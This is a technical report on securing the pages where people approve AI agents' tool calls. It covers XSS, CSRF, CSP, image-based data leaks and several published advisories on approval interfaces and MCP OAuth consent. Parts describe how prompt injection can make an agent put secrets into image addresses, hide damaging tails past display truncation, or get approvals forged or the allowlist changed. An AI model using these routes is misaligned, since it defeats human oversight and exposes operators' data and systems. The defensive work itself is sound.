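Most Markdown converters also let the author mix in raw HTML, but their default settings differ. TYPO3's *Rendering LLM Markdown server-side safely*, written for a content management system, warns that a common PHP converter allows raw HTML by default and calls the converter's configuration a security boundary. TanStack, which publishes open-source tools for web developers, documents a converter that escapes raw HTML and removes executable URLs unless the developer changes the settings. Turning off raw HTML is sensible even with a sanitizer behind it. NVD's *CVE-2026-22813* (2026) reports that the coding agent OpenCode had no sanitizer in its web interface.

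Changing HTML after sanitizing it is risky because the browser may parse it differently the second time. DOMPurify usually returns a string, which the browser must parse again when it is inserted into the page. web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* points out that the meaning of HTML depends on its surroundings. A table cell is valid inside a table but not in an ordinary block of text, and a sanitizer that receives only a string has to parse it without information about where the HTML will go.

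OSV's *GHSA-h8r8-wccr-v5f2* (2026) describes a case of this that researchers at the security company Fluid Attacks found in DOMPurify 3.3.1. Their test application sanitized some HTML, wrapped it in another element and inserted the result. With six kinds of wrapper, including iframe and noscript, but not with an ordinary div, text that had been harmless inside an attribute became live markup. The advisory lists version 3.3.2 as fixed but attributes the problem to the application's second parse, and it recommends sanitizing as close as possible to where the HTML is finally inserted. An approval page that wraps sanitized explanations in a collapsible panel should create the panel first and then insert the explanation. The setHTML method makes this mistake harder to make because it cleans the HTML for the element that will hold it.

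Sanitizing on the server adds another dependency, because DOMPurify needs a browser-like parser and a server has to imitate one in software, usually with jsdom. Cure53 warns that old versions of jsdom have bugs that lead to XSS even when DOMPurify works correctly. Cure53 also doesn't consider the alternative, happy-dom, safe.

### Streamed output and later displays

Many chat interfaces show a model's answer in small pieces as the model produces it. A sanitizer that checks each piece separately can miss code that spans two of them, so Chrome for Developers advises sanitizing all the text received so far before each update. A later piece can also change the meaning of an earlier one. TanStack recommends turning off a feature that reads metadata from the start of a document, because a closing marker that arrives late can turn text already on screen into metadata.

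The page must also sanitize model output before inserting it. A browser can fetch an image as soon as it parses the tag, so removing the tag later doesn't undo the request. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, a secondary account, attributes a leak called SearchLeak to a race condition in displaying streamed HTML.

An approval page can avoid most of this by showing a request only after the model has finished writing it. Nobody should approve half a command, so there is little reason to show the request earlier. In a streamed chat, the approval card can appear once the tool call is complete.

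The same text often appears again in a history page, an email or a search result. Sanitized HTML saved for reuse is safe only in its original place in the page, and only against attacks that version of the sanitizer could block. OWASP notes that people regularly discover ways around sanitizers. If a server instead stores the model's original text and processes it again for each display, later fixes apply even to old requests.

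### Why XSS defeats the defences against CSRF

CSRF defences distinguish the approval page from other pages. Injected code runs inside the approval page, so its requests look like the page's own:

- The browser adds the session cookie, whatever its SameSite setting. The HttpOnly setting stops scripts from reading the cookie but doesn't stop the browser from sending it.
- Origin, Host and Sec-Fetch-Site all have the correct values, because the request really does come from the approval page.
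- The code can read an anti-forgery token anywhere in the page, and it can usually obtain or use a bearer secret too. Cloudflare's sample consent form keeps a copy of its token in a hidden field, which hides it only from the person looking at the screen.

An unguessable request id fails for the same reason. PraisonAI put such an id in the page's address, so a script in the page could work out where to send the approval. Opening the page to inspect a suspicious command was enough to approve it, even if the approver clicked nothing.

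OSV suggests adding a separate secret for each decision, placed away from the fields that an attacker can influence. This could stop an injected form, but it does little against injected code, which can read the whole page. Asking the approver to sign in again doesn't fully solve the problem either, because injected code can display one command, wait for her to authenticate, and submit her approval for another, unless the authentication covers the command.

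The flaw can be on any page that shares the approval page's origin. If the history page displays an old log entry as HTML, code in that entry can load the approval page in the background, read what it needs from it and approve a current request. Every page on that origin needs the same care as the approval page, including error pages and debugging tools that nobody expects an approver to open.

### Content Security Policy with nonces

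Developers make mistakes with encoding, so a second layer should limit the damage. A strict CSP can stop injected scripts from running. For each response, the server generates a random value, called a nonce, and places it in both the CSP header and the tags of its own scripts. The browser runs only scripts with the matching nonce, so it blocks a script element in the model's text. It also blocks code in event-handler attributes.

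Cloudflare's sample policy allows scripts with the nonce and also any script file from the page's own origin. If the approval server also serves files that the agent created, such as reports or build output, injected markup could load one of them as a script. A policy that allows only scripts with the nonce prevents this. The sample also allows styles written directly in the page, which would let injected markup cover or hide the command.

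CSP can't stop injected code from forging an approval once that code runs, because the policy has to let the page contact its own decision endpoint. If the page sends its decisions by script, the policy can still forbid all form submissions, which would stop an injected "Show details" button from submitting a form.

Website Spec, a reference on web standards, explains that a nonce doesn't stop attacks that misuse code already on the page. For example, a trusted script may read an address from an element in the page and load more code from there. If the model's text can create such an element, the script will load code from the address in that text.

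OWASP supports CSP as an additional layer but warns against relying on it alone. CSP's history explains some of that caution. Mozilla, which led work on the standard in 2009, says too few websites adopted it, because existing sites had to change their architecture and needed continuing expert review. Browser developers have since added Trusted Types and setHTML, which require less rebuilding. The obstacles are also smaller for a new approval page, which can start with a strict policy and may have one or two scripts, all from the same developer.

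### Trusted Types

Trusted Types restricts injection sinks, the places where a browser can turn a string into code. Examples are the innerHTML property and eval, which runs a string as JavaScript. With enforcement on, the browser rejects ordinary strings at these sinks and accepts only special objects produced by a policy, which is a function the developer defines. For HTML, that function would normally call a sanitizer.

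MDN's *Trusted Types API* describes two CSP rules that control Trusted Types. One turns on enforcement, and the other lists the names of permitted policies, so that a third-party package can't create a weaker policy unnoticed. A developer can find forgotten uses of innerHTML by turning on enforcement and looking for errors. If the page's scripts use only textContent and setHTML, they may not need a policy.

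All major browsers have supported Trusted Types since February 2026, so the OWASP cheat sheet's recommendation to use it only in Chromium-based browsers is out of date. For older browsers, MDN provides a few lines of code that keep the sanitizing step but not the enforcement.

Trusted Types wouldn't have prevented the PraisonAI flaw, because the server put the model's text into the page before sending it. The browser parsed that HTML as part of the original document, without any call to innerHTML. A nonce-based CSP covers that case, so the two mechanisms work best together. Neither checks whether the developer's own functions work properly, so the browser will accept a Trusted Types policy that returns its input unchanged, even though it gives no protection.

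### Sandboxed frames

Sometimes the approver needs to see more than formatted text, such as a preview of a web page that the agent has changed. A sanitizer that allowed enough HTML for a realistic preview would allow too much to be safe on the approval page. The preview therefore belongs in an iframe with the sandbox attribute, which blocks scripts and form submissions unless the developer permits them.

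The sandbox also keeps the content in a separate origin, away from the approval page and its token, unless the developer adds the allow-same-origin setting. If the developer also allows scripts and the content comes from the approval server, its code can reach the surrounding page and remove the sandbox. Requests from a properly isolated frame have "null" in the Origin header, which is another reason for the decision endpoint to reject that value.

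The preview should also come from a different origin than the approval page. If it has an address on the approval server, someone can open that address in a separate tab, where the frame's sandbox attribute doesn't apply, and the preview's code would run with the approval page's authority. The server can also add a sandbox rule to the response, which restricts the preview both in the frame and in a separate tab.

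Content inside a frame can still show a false command or a convincing copy of the Approve button, although a click on the copy won't reach the decision endpoint. The real command and buttons should therefore stay outside the frame, and the preview should have a visible border. The approval page should treat any messages from the frame as untrusted text and never accept them as decisions.

### Images and links that leak data

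An attacker may be able to steal data without running any code. When a page displays a remote image, the browser automatically requests it from the server that hosts it, and the server's owner can read the whole image address. An attacker can use prompt injection to tell the model to put private data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. The approver's browser then sends that data to the attacker when it loads the image.

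An approval page that loads images automatically can let an agent send data without approval. Suppose the developer's agent may read files freely but needs approval for every network request. A hijacked agent could propose any command and include in its explanation an image whose address contains a password from one of those files. Her browser would send the password as soon as she opened the page, so denying the command would not prevent the leak.

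This type of leak has recurred in chat interfaces. Willison (2024) reported it in GitHub's Copilot Chat and listed ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the earlier cases. GitHub fixed it by blocking Markdown images from untrusted domains. VerSprite's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Continue* describes the same problem in Continue, a coding assistant whose developers have since released a fix.

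An image inserted by this method can reveal only information available to the model when it wrote the text. If the page also fails to encode that text, an image tag with an unfinished address can reveal more, because the browser reads the part of the page that follows as part of the address and sends it with the image request. That part may include the anti-forgery token. Browsers block some of these requests, but encoding the text is the reliable fix.

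Approval pages rarely need remote images, so the sanitizer can remove them all. It should do this in the generated HTML, because Markdown has more than one way to write an image. According to trackr.live, the EchoLeak attack of 2025 used a form that places the address apart from the image. The CSP should also limit images to the page's own origin, which covers background images in style rules too. Cloudflare's sample policy leaves this leak open because it allows images from any https address, presumably so that consent pages can show client logos. An image proxy on the approval server doesn't close the leak if it will fetch any address the model supplies, since the data still travels in the address.

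Links are less dangerous because the approver has to click them, but an ordinary CSP doesn't restrict where a link leads, and a link's text can differ from its destination. The page can show the full address as plain text beside the link, or leave the address unclickable so the approver has to copy it. The small inconvenience seems worth it on a page where people decide whether to run commands on a production server.

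## Published flaws in approval pages and agent control interfaces

Two advisories from June 2026 describe flaws in the approval interfaces of released software. PraisonAI's approval page ran text from the model as code, and Network-AI's approval server accepted decisions from anyone who could reach it. Either flaw could let a shell command run that nobody had approved.

A security advisory is a public notice about a flaw in a program. It usually gives the cause, the affected versions, the possible harm and the fixed version. Most of the advisories discussed here first appeared on the code-hosting service GitHub, which assigns identifiers that start with GHSA. Identifiers that start with CVE come from an international catalogue, and databases such as OSV copy entries from both.

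Many advisories also include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In version 3.1, the score depends on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether it needs an account, and whether a victim has to do something. It also depends on the harm to confidentiality (whether the attacker can read data), integrity (whether they can change it) and availability (whether they can make the system unusable). The score measures how bad an attack could be and doesn't account for how likely one is.

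### PraisonAI: opening the page could approve the request

PraisonAI's HTTPApproval component asks a person to approve risky tool calls, such as those that run commands or delete files. The component put the model's text into the approval page without encoding it, so code in a tool call's argument could approve the request as soon as the approver opened the page. PraisonAI would then run the tool with the privileges of its process. According to OSV, a single argument could hold both a working shell command and the code that approved it.

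The flaw was present from version 4.5.2, which introduced HTTPApproval, until 4.6.59. OSV lists more than 150 affected releases. The project had already fixed unsanitized agent output elsewhere in the program, but that fix did not cover HTTPApproval.

GitLab's *GHSA-63v4-w882-g4x2* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8. The score is based on an easy attack over the network that needs no account, requires one action by the victim, and does high harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. That action is opening the approval page, which is part of an approver's job.

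The person who reported the flaw tested it without a browser. A test program created a pending request, downloaded the approval page and confirmed that it contained an unencoded script element. The program then sent the approval itself, and PraisonAI marked the request as approved. The test stopped before the command ran. The evidence for the flaw is still strong, because the only other step left out was running the script in a browser, which a browser would do under the ordinary rules for reading HTML.

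OSV recommends regression tests in addition to encoding. It also suggests moving the page's own script out of the HTML so that a strict CSP can block injected scripts without breaking the Approve button.

### A suggested patch that hides the end of long commands

The advisory includes a sample patch that encodes each argument but shows at most 200 characters of it. If a value is longer, the page displays the first 197 characters and three dots, so the approver can't see the whole command. The patch cuts the text before encoding it, which is the right order, because cutting it afterward could split an HTML entity.

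The cut affects only the display, so PraisonAI would run the full command. In the earlier example, a few file paths and options could easily push the developer's deployment command past 200 characters, and the name of the target server might come last. An attacker could also make the agent propose a command with a harmless beginning and a damaging end. This attack needs no script, so neither encoding nor a CSP would prevent it.

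The original page probably cut off long arguments too, because the reporter's test checked that the page had not shortened its 175-character argument. Neither OSV nor GitLab describes the code in PraisonAI 4.6.59. A team that uses HTTPApproval can check whether its version cuts off long arguments by submitting a long, harmless one and looking for its last word on the page. A better design wraps long values or lets the approver scroll through them. If the page has to collapse a value, it can keep the Approve button inactive until the approver expands that value.

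Shortened text can cause an automated check to fail in the same way. CraftedSignal's *Network-AI*, a threat-feed summary, describes a flaw in another Network-AI component, which checked commands against a list of forbidden ones. The component shortened its input to 500 characters, so an attacker could put the forbidden part after that point. The summary is brief and secondhand, so it is weaker evidence than a full advisory.

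### Network-AI: anyone who could reach the inbox could approve

Network-AI's ApprovalInbox holds file writes, shell commands and spending until a person approves or denies them. Its server runs only if a developer starts it. The server provides endpoints for approving and denying requests, a list of pending requests and a live stream of updates.

The inbox required no sign-in and sent a wildcard CORS header, so it was open to websites the operator visited and to other programs on the same machine. *Network-AI*, the security company Corgea's copy of the full advisory, adds that anyone on a network could approve requests if the operator had made the inbox available on that network.

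In the reporter's test, the request's id had 16 hexadecimal digits, far too many to guess, but the server returned the id to anyone who asked for the list. PraisonAI's ids were not exposed, but an attacker could inject code into the page. Network-AI's server accepted approvals from outside the page, so an attacker didn't need to inject any code.

According to the advisory, an attacker's website can approve only actions the agent has already proposed. That may limit the harm if the agent behaves well, but an attacker who also uses prompt injection could influence the proposals as well as the approvals. The attacker could also deny legitimate requests or read the commands, file paths and justifications in the queue.

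The inbox took the approver's name from the request and recorded "anonymous" if it was missing. A forged approval could therefore carry a real employee's name. Developers couldn't fix any of this through configuration, because the component had no password option and hard-coded the wildcard header.

The maintainer had already fixed missing authentication in the project's MCP server, which gives AI applications access to Network-AI's tools. The fixes came in versions 5.1.3, 5.4.5 and 5.7.2, the last of which addressed an empty default secret, a flaw that GitLab scores at 9.1. The project's threat model included an attacker who sends requests over the network without signing in, but its list of components that accept network requests omitted ApprovalInbox, and the inbox never received the same protections.

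### Why the flaw has two scores

The advisory proposes a score of 5.9 for an attack from a website and 8.1 for a direct request. The attacks have the same effect but differ in how easy they are to carry out.

| CVSS 3.1 input | Website attacks an inbox on 127.0.0.1 | Attacker contacts the inbox directly |
|---|---|---|
| Attack route | Network (0.85) | Network (0.85) |
| Difficulty | High (0.44) | Low (0.77) |
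| Account | Not needed (0.85) | Not needed (0.85) |
| Victim's action | Needed (0.62) | Not needed (0.85) |
| Harm to confidentiality | Low (0.22) | Low (0.22) |
| Harm to integrity | High (0.56) | High (0.56) |
| Harm to availability | None (0) | None (0) |
| Score in the advisory | 5.9 | 8.1 |

For flaws like this one, CVSS adds two quantities and rounds the sum up to one decimal place:

exploitability = 8.22 × route × difficulty × account × victim's action

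impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

C, I and A are the values for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The impact is 4.217 in both cases. Exploitability is 1.620 for the website and 3.887 for the direct request. The sums, 5.837 and 8.104, round up to 5.9 and 8.2, so the advisory's higher figure is 0.1 too low.

The 5.9 score applies to an inbox on a developer's laptop, where the attack requires a hostile page to be open in her browser while a request is pending. A company that put the inbox on its office network should use the higher score. OSV's *CVE-2026-58482* (2026) lists only 5.9, so a company that sorts its updates by score could leave an exposed inbox unpatched for too long.

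The gap between Network-AI's published score of 5.9 and PraisonAI's 8.8 is also misleading and doesn't establish which flaw was worse. In both programs, an attacker could get a pending shell command approved. PraisonAI's score includes the damage the approved tool could do. Network-AI's score includes only limited disclosure and an unauthorized change, and it is based on the attack being difficult. With PraisonAI's inputs, the website attack on Network-AI would also score 8.8.

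### Network-AI's optional secret

Version 5.12.2 lets the operator set a secret, which any request to approve or deny must then include in the Authorization header. The reporter had asked for a mandatory secret, a server that refuses an empty one, protection for the list of requests if possible, and no wildcard header. The maintainer instead kept the secret optional and told operators to set one if they expose the inbox on a network.

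That instruction doesn't cover a developer who runs the inbox only on her own machine. NVD's *CVE-2026-58482* says that the check applies when the operator has set a secret. VulnCheck's *Network-AI 5.12.2 through 5.13.3 Missing Authorization via ApprovalInbox*, an advisory from a vulnerability-research company, reports that all responses in those versions still carried the wildcard header. Together, these records imply that a website could still read the ids and send forged approvals to a default installation, unless the browser's local network prompt stopped it. This inference is well supported, but none of the records describes a test of the default configuration.

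An operator who set a secret was protected against forged decisions but not against disclosure. According to VulnCheck, the server did not check the secret when someone requested the list, a single pending request, the statistics or the live stream. Because of the wildcard header, any website the operator visited could read the commands, file paths, justifications and risk levels. VulnCheck calls this an incomplete fix of the original flaw. The patched build had passed all 3,269 of the project's tests, so the tests evidently didn't check that the read routes reject requests without the secret.

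It is unclear which version fixes this flaw, because OSV's *CVE-2026-64622* (2026) lists 5.13.3 as both the last affected version and the fixed one. An operator should choose a later version, set a secret, and confirm that every route rejects requests that lack the secret.

This flaw has a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.3. The inputs to that score include high ratings for harm to integrity and availability, although the description mentions only disclosure. As a result, a flaw that let outsiders read pending requests has a much higher published score than the one that let them approve those requests.

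### Changes to the approval settings

MLflow and PraisonAI both had flaws that let an attacker change the approval settings instead of forging individual decisions.

MLflow 3.9.0 introduced an assistant that can pass work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Other websites could switch the assistant to full access, and NVD's *CVE-2026-2611* (2026) reports that this access allowed arbitrary commands to run through Claude Code. Version 3.10.0 fixed the flaw. NVD has not scored it under CVSS 4.0.

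PraisonAI's gateway, a server separate from the HTTPApproval page, keeps a list of tools that can run without review. According to GCVE's *GHSA-4WR3-F4P3-5WJH* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, the endpoint that edits this list required a token only if the operator had configured one, and the default configuration had none. With no token set, anyone who could reach the gateway could add a shell tool to the list, and later calls to it would run without review.

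An operator would have had trouble noticing the change. It had no effect until the agent next used the tool, and then the only sign was a missing prompt. The gateway kept no log of changes to the list. When it approved a call automatically, it gave the reason as "allow-always", which looked like a choice the operator had made earlier. The list existed only in memory, so the change lasted until the gateway restarted.

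GCVE rates this flaw as high severity, and the CVSS inputs give a score of 7.9. That score is for an attacker who can already run a program on the operator's machine. According to the advisory, a separate wildcard CORS flaw let any website the operator visited carry out the attack, but the score does not account for that combination.

The advisory recommends always requiring a token for approval endpoints, even during development. Its alternative is to block five named high-risk tools from being added to the list. That seems much weaker, since developers choose their own tool names and a shell tool with a different name would still be accepted.

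PraisonAI fixed the allowlist in version 4.5.128, but the reporter of the HTTPApproval flaw confirmed that this release still contained that flaw. Users who upgraded in April to protect the approval settings therefore still had an unsafe approval page.

### Approval commands that skipped a permission check

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that can take commands through chat services such as Discord. It gives each connected client a set of permissions, and a client needs the approval permission to approve or deny a pending command. OpenClaw checked this permission when a client called the decision function directly.

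A client could also approve by sending a chat command, which skipped the check. According to NVD (2026, CVE-2026-28473), OpenClaw passed the command to the decision function through an internal client with high privileges, so someone with only general write permission could approve or deny requests. This is another confused deputy, but it involves no browser, and CSRF defences would not help. Version 2026.2.2 fixed the flaw.

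VulnCheck, which supplied the record, changed the CVSS inputs the day after publication. The original inputs assumed that the attacker needed no account, and they give a score of 9.8. The revised inputs require an account and remove the harm to confidentiality, which lowers the score to 8.1. The revision fits the description better because the attacker needs write permission and gains control over decisions, not direct access to data.

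GCVE's *GHSA-98HH-7GHG-X6RQ* (2026) reports a similar flaw that appeared within weeks. OpenClaw's text command for approvals on Discord ignored the operator's list of approvers, so any Discord user with permission to send commands could approve a command waiting to run on the host computer. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.3.24, and version 2026.3.28 fixed it.

Developers can easily forget to add a permission check to each new route. A more reliable design puts the check inside the function that records the decision, so it applies to every route. This requires each route to pass on the original sender's identity. Before the February repair, the decision function received only the identity of the internal client, which had permission to do anything.

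### Flaws in the wider control interface

Operators often chat with the agent and change its settings in the same interface where they approve requests, so a flaw elsewhere in that interface can affect approvals.

OpenClaw's control interface trusted a connection setting that an outsider could supply. An attacker could use this to obtain the operator's credential and change the agent's safety settings, even on an installation limited to loopback. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) scores the flaw at 8.8 and lists 2026.1.29 as the fixed version.

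OpenCode's web interface didn't sanitize the model's responses and had no content security policy (CSP) to limit the damage from any code in them. The NVD record doesn't cover approvals, but such code could have reached any approval button in the same interface. Version 1.1.10 fixed the flaw.

OpenCode's scores differ even more than Network-AI's. GitHub gave the flaw 9.4 under CVSS 4.0, while NIST, the US standards institute that runs NVD, gave it 6.1 under CVSS 3.1. GitHub rated the harm to systems beyond the web interface as high. A score of 6.1 is typical for an XSS flaw that exposes or changes a limited amount of data in a browser, which may be reasonable for an ordinary website. But a coding agent's interface can give access to files and commands, so GitHub's assessment seems closer to the possible harm.

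### Comparison of the advisories

| Program and component | Cause | What an attacker could do | CVSS score | Version with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PraisonAI, HTTPApproval | Tool arguments not encoded | Approve a request when the approver opened its page | 8.8 (3.1) | 4.6.59 |
| Network-AI, ApprovalInbox (CVE-2026-58482) | No authentication; wildcard CORS | Read, approve or deny pending requests | 5.9 or 8.1 (3.1) | 5.12.2, incomplete |
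| Network-AI, ApprovalInbox (CVE-2026-64622) | Secret not checked on read routes | Read pending requests | 9.3 (4.0) | Unclear; choose one after 5.13.3 |
| MLflow, Assistant | Faulty origin check | Give the assistant full access | No 4.0 score from NVD | 3.10.0 |
| PraisonAI, allowlist | No authentication by default | Let chosen tools run without review | 7.9 (3.1, calculated from the inputs) | 4.5.128 |
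| OpenClaw, control interface | Untrusted connection setting | Obtain a credential and change settings | 8.8 (3.1) | 2026.1.29 |
| OpenClaw, chat command | Permission not checked on one route | Approve without the approval permission | 8.1 (3.1, calculated from the revised inputs) | 2026.2.2 |
| OpenClaw, Discord command | List of approvers ignored | Approve without being on the list | Not compared | 2026.3.28 |
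| OpenCode, web interface | No sanitizer or CSP | Run code in the interface | 6.1 (3.1) or 9.4 (4.0) | 1.1.10 |

Several of these projects had the right protection in one place but not in another. OpenClaw checked permissions on direct calls but not on chat commands. Network-AI protected its MCP server before its approval inbox, and in the inbox it protected decisions before lists. PraisonAI fixed one display of agent output but left another unsafe. A complete list of routes and displays may therefore help a development team as much as better knowledge of CSRF and XSS.

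The table doesn't reliably show which program is safest today, because it mixes two versions of CVSS and scores from several organizations, and each project has probably changed since its flaws were published. A team assessing its own risk should start with how its installation is exposed and what its agent can do. A forged approval matters far more if the waiting command can delete a production database than if it can only create a draft.

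### Limits of advisories as evidence

These advisories establish specific flaws in particular versions. The PraisonAI and Network-AI reports are especially good evidence because they identify the faulty code and include repeatable tests. Both projects' maintainers released fixes, which suggests that they accepted the findings.

None of the advisories reports an attack on a real user. NVD labels some links "Exploit", which means the linked page explains or demonstrates an attack, not that anyone has used it against a victim. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a successful attack could leave little trace. A forged approval looks like a real one in the agent's records, Network-AI accepted any name for the approver, and PraisonAI kept no log of changes to its allowlist.

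The advisories also can't show how common these flaws are. These programs are not a random sample, and there is no count of the approval pages that researchers examined and found safe. Open-source projects are easier to inspect, while a company that finds a flaw in its internal dashboard may fix it without publishing anything. PraisonAI, Network-AI and OpenClaw each appear more than once in the table. That could mean their code is weaker, that more people have examined it, or that their maintainers publish more openly.

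Whether a weakness becomes an advisory can depend on the tool's documentation. According to Glama's directory entry for *Agent Inbox*, another local approval tool, it has no authentication, and anyone with access to the machine and port can approve. The developer presents this as the intended design for one person on one machine. Network-AI had a similar design, but its documentation listed the inbox as a security measure and never mentioned the missing authentication. The reporter cited this in arguing that the design was a flaw. Agent Inbox might still be exposed to other websites, depending on whether it checks where requests come from, but a count of advisories would not include it.

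The number of affected users is unknown too. Developers have to start Network-AI's inbox themselves, and HTTPApproval is only one of PraisonAI's approval methods, so many people who installed the affected versions may never have used either component. Download counts would therefore overstate the number of exposed approval pages.

Several databases agree about each flaw, but their agreement adds little confirmation. The entries for Network-AI at NVD, OSV, GitLab and Corgea repeat text and scores from the same original report. The later discovery that the repair was incomplete is more informative, because VulnCheck credits it to a different researcher, who must have examined the repaired version. To estimate how often approval pages fail, researchers would have to choose a sample of deployed pages before knowing which were faulty, and test them all the same way.

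## Consent pages for AI clients: what a study of deployed servers found

Approval on a consent page can cover everything an AI application later does with an account, so a flaw there can do more harm than a single forged decision. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* describes such flaws in MCP servers that well-known companies had already opened to their customers. An attacker could gain access to a customer's account by getting the customer to click one malicious link. The servers were legitimate, but they had flaws in how they obtained consent and carried it from one step to the next.

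### How an application gets access to an account

MCP authorization uses OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without revealing a password. Suppose the developer wants her coding agent to look up failed payments at the company that processes payments for her web shop.

| OAuth term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The program that wants access | Her agent program |
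| Authorization server | The service that asks for consent and issues credentials | The payment company's sign-in service |
| Scope | A named permission | Reading payments |
| Redirect address | Where the browser goes after the decision | A loopback address on her laptop |
| Authorization code | A short-lived value that the browser carries to the redirect address | Proof that she agreed |
| Access token | The credential that the client gets in exchange for the code | What the agent program sends with each later request |
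| State value | A random value that the client sends at the start and expects back at the end | A link between the request and the reply |

Whoever controls the redirect address receives the authorization code. The Model Context Protocol's security rules therefore require an authorization server to accept a request only if its redirect address exactly matches the registered one. The state value protects the client against CSRF. The client should discard any reply whose state value it didn't send from that browser, because someone else may have started the flow.

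A client normally needs an ID before it can ask for access. A conventional web company gets one by registering with each provider by hand, but this is impractical for AI applications, which may connect to any server a user chooses. Dynamic client registration lets the client register itself by sending a name and its redirect addresses to the authorization server, which returns an ID. Unless the server adds checks, the client can register under any name.

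### One shared identity for many clients

Obsidian tested 660 authorization endpoints and found that only 27 supported dynamic registration. It attributes the low number to the risk of spam, phishing and denial of service, and to companies' reluctance to change sign-in systems that already work.

Many operators therefore run the MCP server as a proxy between the AI application and the provider. The proxy acts as an authorization server that accepts dynamic registration from AI applications, and it connects to the provider as a single client, which the operator registered by hand under one fixed ID. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025), an advisory about the MCP framework FastMCP, describes this arrangement with Microsoft's Entra ID, which doesn't support dynamic registration. Operators who don't use such a proxy may lose users. InfoQ (2026) reports that Microsoft released its hosted Azure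 DevOps MCP server without support for Claude, ChatGPT or Cursor, because Entra lacks the registration methods those clients need.

The shared ID is a problem when the provider remembers consent. Once the developer has approved the proxy, the provider may skip its consent page on later visits, even if the request comes from a different AI application, because every request carries the same ID. The proxy receives a valid code for the developer's account, then issues its own code to whichever client started the flow. If an attacker registered that client, the attacker gets access without the developer seeing a consent page.

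This is the confused deputy problem again. In a forged approval the browser is the deputy, and here it is the proxy, which uses the access she gave it on behalf of a client she never approved. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists four conditions that together make the attack possible:

- The proxy uses one fixed ID with the provider.
- The proxy lets clients register dynamically.
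- The provider remembers consent in a cookie.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent for each client before it contacts the provider.

An operator usually can't change how another company's sign-in service remembers consent, and turning off dynamic registration would shut out many clients. The remaining option is to give the proxy its own consent page.

PKCE, OAuth's protection against stolen codes, doesn't replace the consent page. The protocol requires clients to use PKCE, in which the client creates a secret at the start of the flow and must present it to exchange the code. This stops a thief who intercepts someone else's code, because the thief doesn't have the secret. In the confused deputy attack, the attacker's own client started the flow, so it already has the secret.

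### What Obsidian found on live servers

Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors released fixes in late September. The MCP guidance changed on November 25, 2025. An older version that Glama reposted already warned of the confused deputy problem, so the revision mainly gave developers more explicit instructions for preventing it.

In one of the two cases that Obsidian describes in detail, a server whose owner it doesn't name had no consent page. The provider behind the server didn't ask for consent either, because it had marked the proxy as trusted. That implies that even customers who had never connected an AI application were at risk. The server also put the client's redirect address inside the state value and relied on it when the browser came back, so anyone who altered the value could choose where the authorization code went. A state value should be a random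 reference to data that the server keeps.

The same server issued tokens that contained the customer's username and access key. An attacker with such a token could use the company's underlying service directly, bypassing any limits that the MCP server placed on its tools.

The other case is the payment company Square. Its MCP server did ask for consent, but it didn't check that somebody had approved the client in the same browser that returned from Square's sign-in service. Anyone who had authorized the server before could lose control of their account with one click. In Obsidian's demonstration, the resulting token worked for calls to Square's systems, which held transaction histories and bank account details.

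Square told Obsidian that someone else had already reported the problem. Square's first fix restricted the redirect addresses that new clients could register, but existing clients kept their old addresses, and the attack still worked through those clients. An operator who adds such a rule should also apply it to existing clients, or check the redirect address against it at every authorization.

Obsidian still recommends restricting redirect addresses as an additional defence. It found working servers that accepted only loopback addresses, address schemes of particular desktop programs, and approved domains.

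These cases are good evidence that the flaws reached production, since Obsidian tested live services and the vendors changed them. Obsidian doesn't report that anyone used the flaws against a real customer.

### Ask for consent for each client

Obsidian describes three defences, each addressing a weakness in the one before. The first is a consent page on the proxy, which the approver sees before the proxy sends her to the provider. The provider records approval only for the proxy's shared ID, so the proxy has to keep its own record of which clients each person has approved.

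The page must also tell the approver what she is approving. Obsidian found consent prompts that left out the client's name or redirect address. Such a prompt asks for consent for each client, but the approver can't tell that this client isn't hers. Even a good prompt works only if she reads it, and Obsidian reports no test of how many people would reject an unfamiliar client.

### Tie the flow to the browser that gave consent

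A consent page on the proxy isn't enough, because the user approves the client in one request and completes the flow in another, after visiting the provider. If nothing links those requests, one person can approve the client and another person's browser can finish the flow. The proxy then pairs the first person's approval with the second person's account, which is how Square's server failed.

The proxy can fix this by creating a random state value when the approver agrees and tying it to a cookie in her browser. When a browser returns from the provider, the proxy issues a code only if the returned state matches the one tied to that browser's cookie.

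The proxy must not set this cookie before she agrees. A cookie set when the page loads would prove only that her browser had visited the page. The browser would then already hold a valid cookie, so an attacker could send it past the consent page.

FastMCP had the same weakness after the guidance changed. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) describes a flaw in FastMCP's OAuth proxy, scores it at 8.2 under CVSS 4.0, and lists 3.2.0 as the fixed version. According to Safety's *PyPI* (2026), the proxy accepted any valid pair of state value and provider code without checking that the same browser session had completed the consent step. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) adds that GitHub skips its own consent page for clients a user has already authorized, which made the missing check exploitable. A mistake in a framework can affect every server built with it, including servers whose developers wrote no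 consent code.

Many proxies let a returning user skip the consent page for a client she has approved before, which can reopen the gap. Aikido (2026) reports that in some configurations of FastMCP 3.2.0 to 3.2.4, another website could trigger this shortcut. Version 3.2.0 was also the release that fixed the previous flaw. Version 3.3.0 checks the Sec-Fetch-Site header and shows the consent page if the request came from another site or the header is missing. AI applications that run on their own websites also send users from another site, so their users will probably have to confirm more often, which seems a reasonable tradeoff.

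### Keep other subdomains from setting the cookie

The cookie check also has a weakness. The server receives only a cookie's name and value, so it can't determine who set it. A page on one subdomain can set a cookie for the whole parent domain, and the browser then sends that cookie to the other subdomains.

A proxy that relies on the provider for sign-in doesn't yet know who the approver is when it asks for consent. Its cookie is therefore anonymous, and the proxy can't compare it with the signed-in user as an ordinary website could. An attacker who controls a forgotten subdomain, or finds an XSS flaw on one, can plant a cookie from their own session in the approver's browser. The cookie then matches the state value, and the proxy's check passes.

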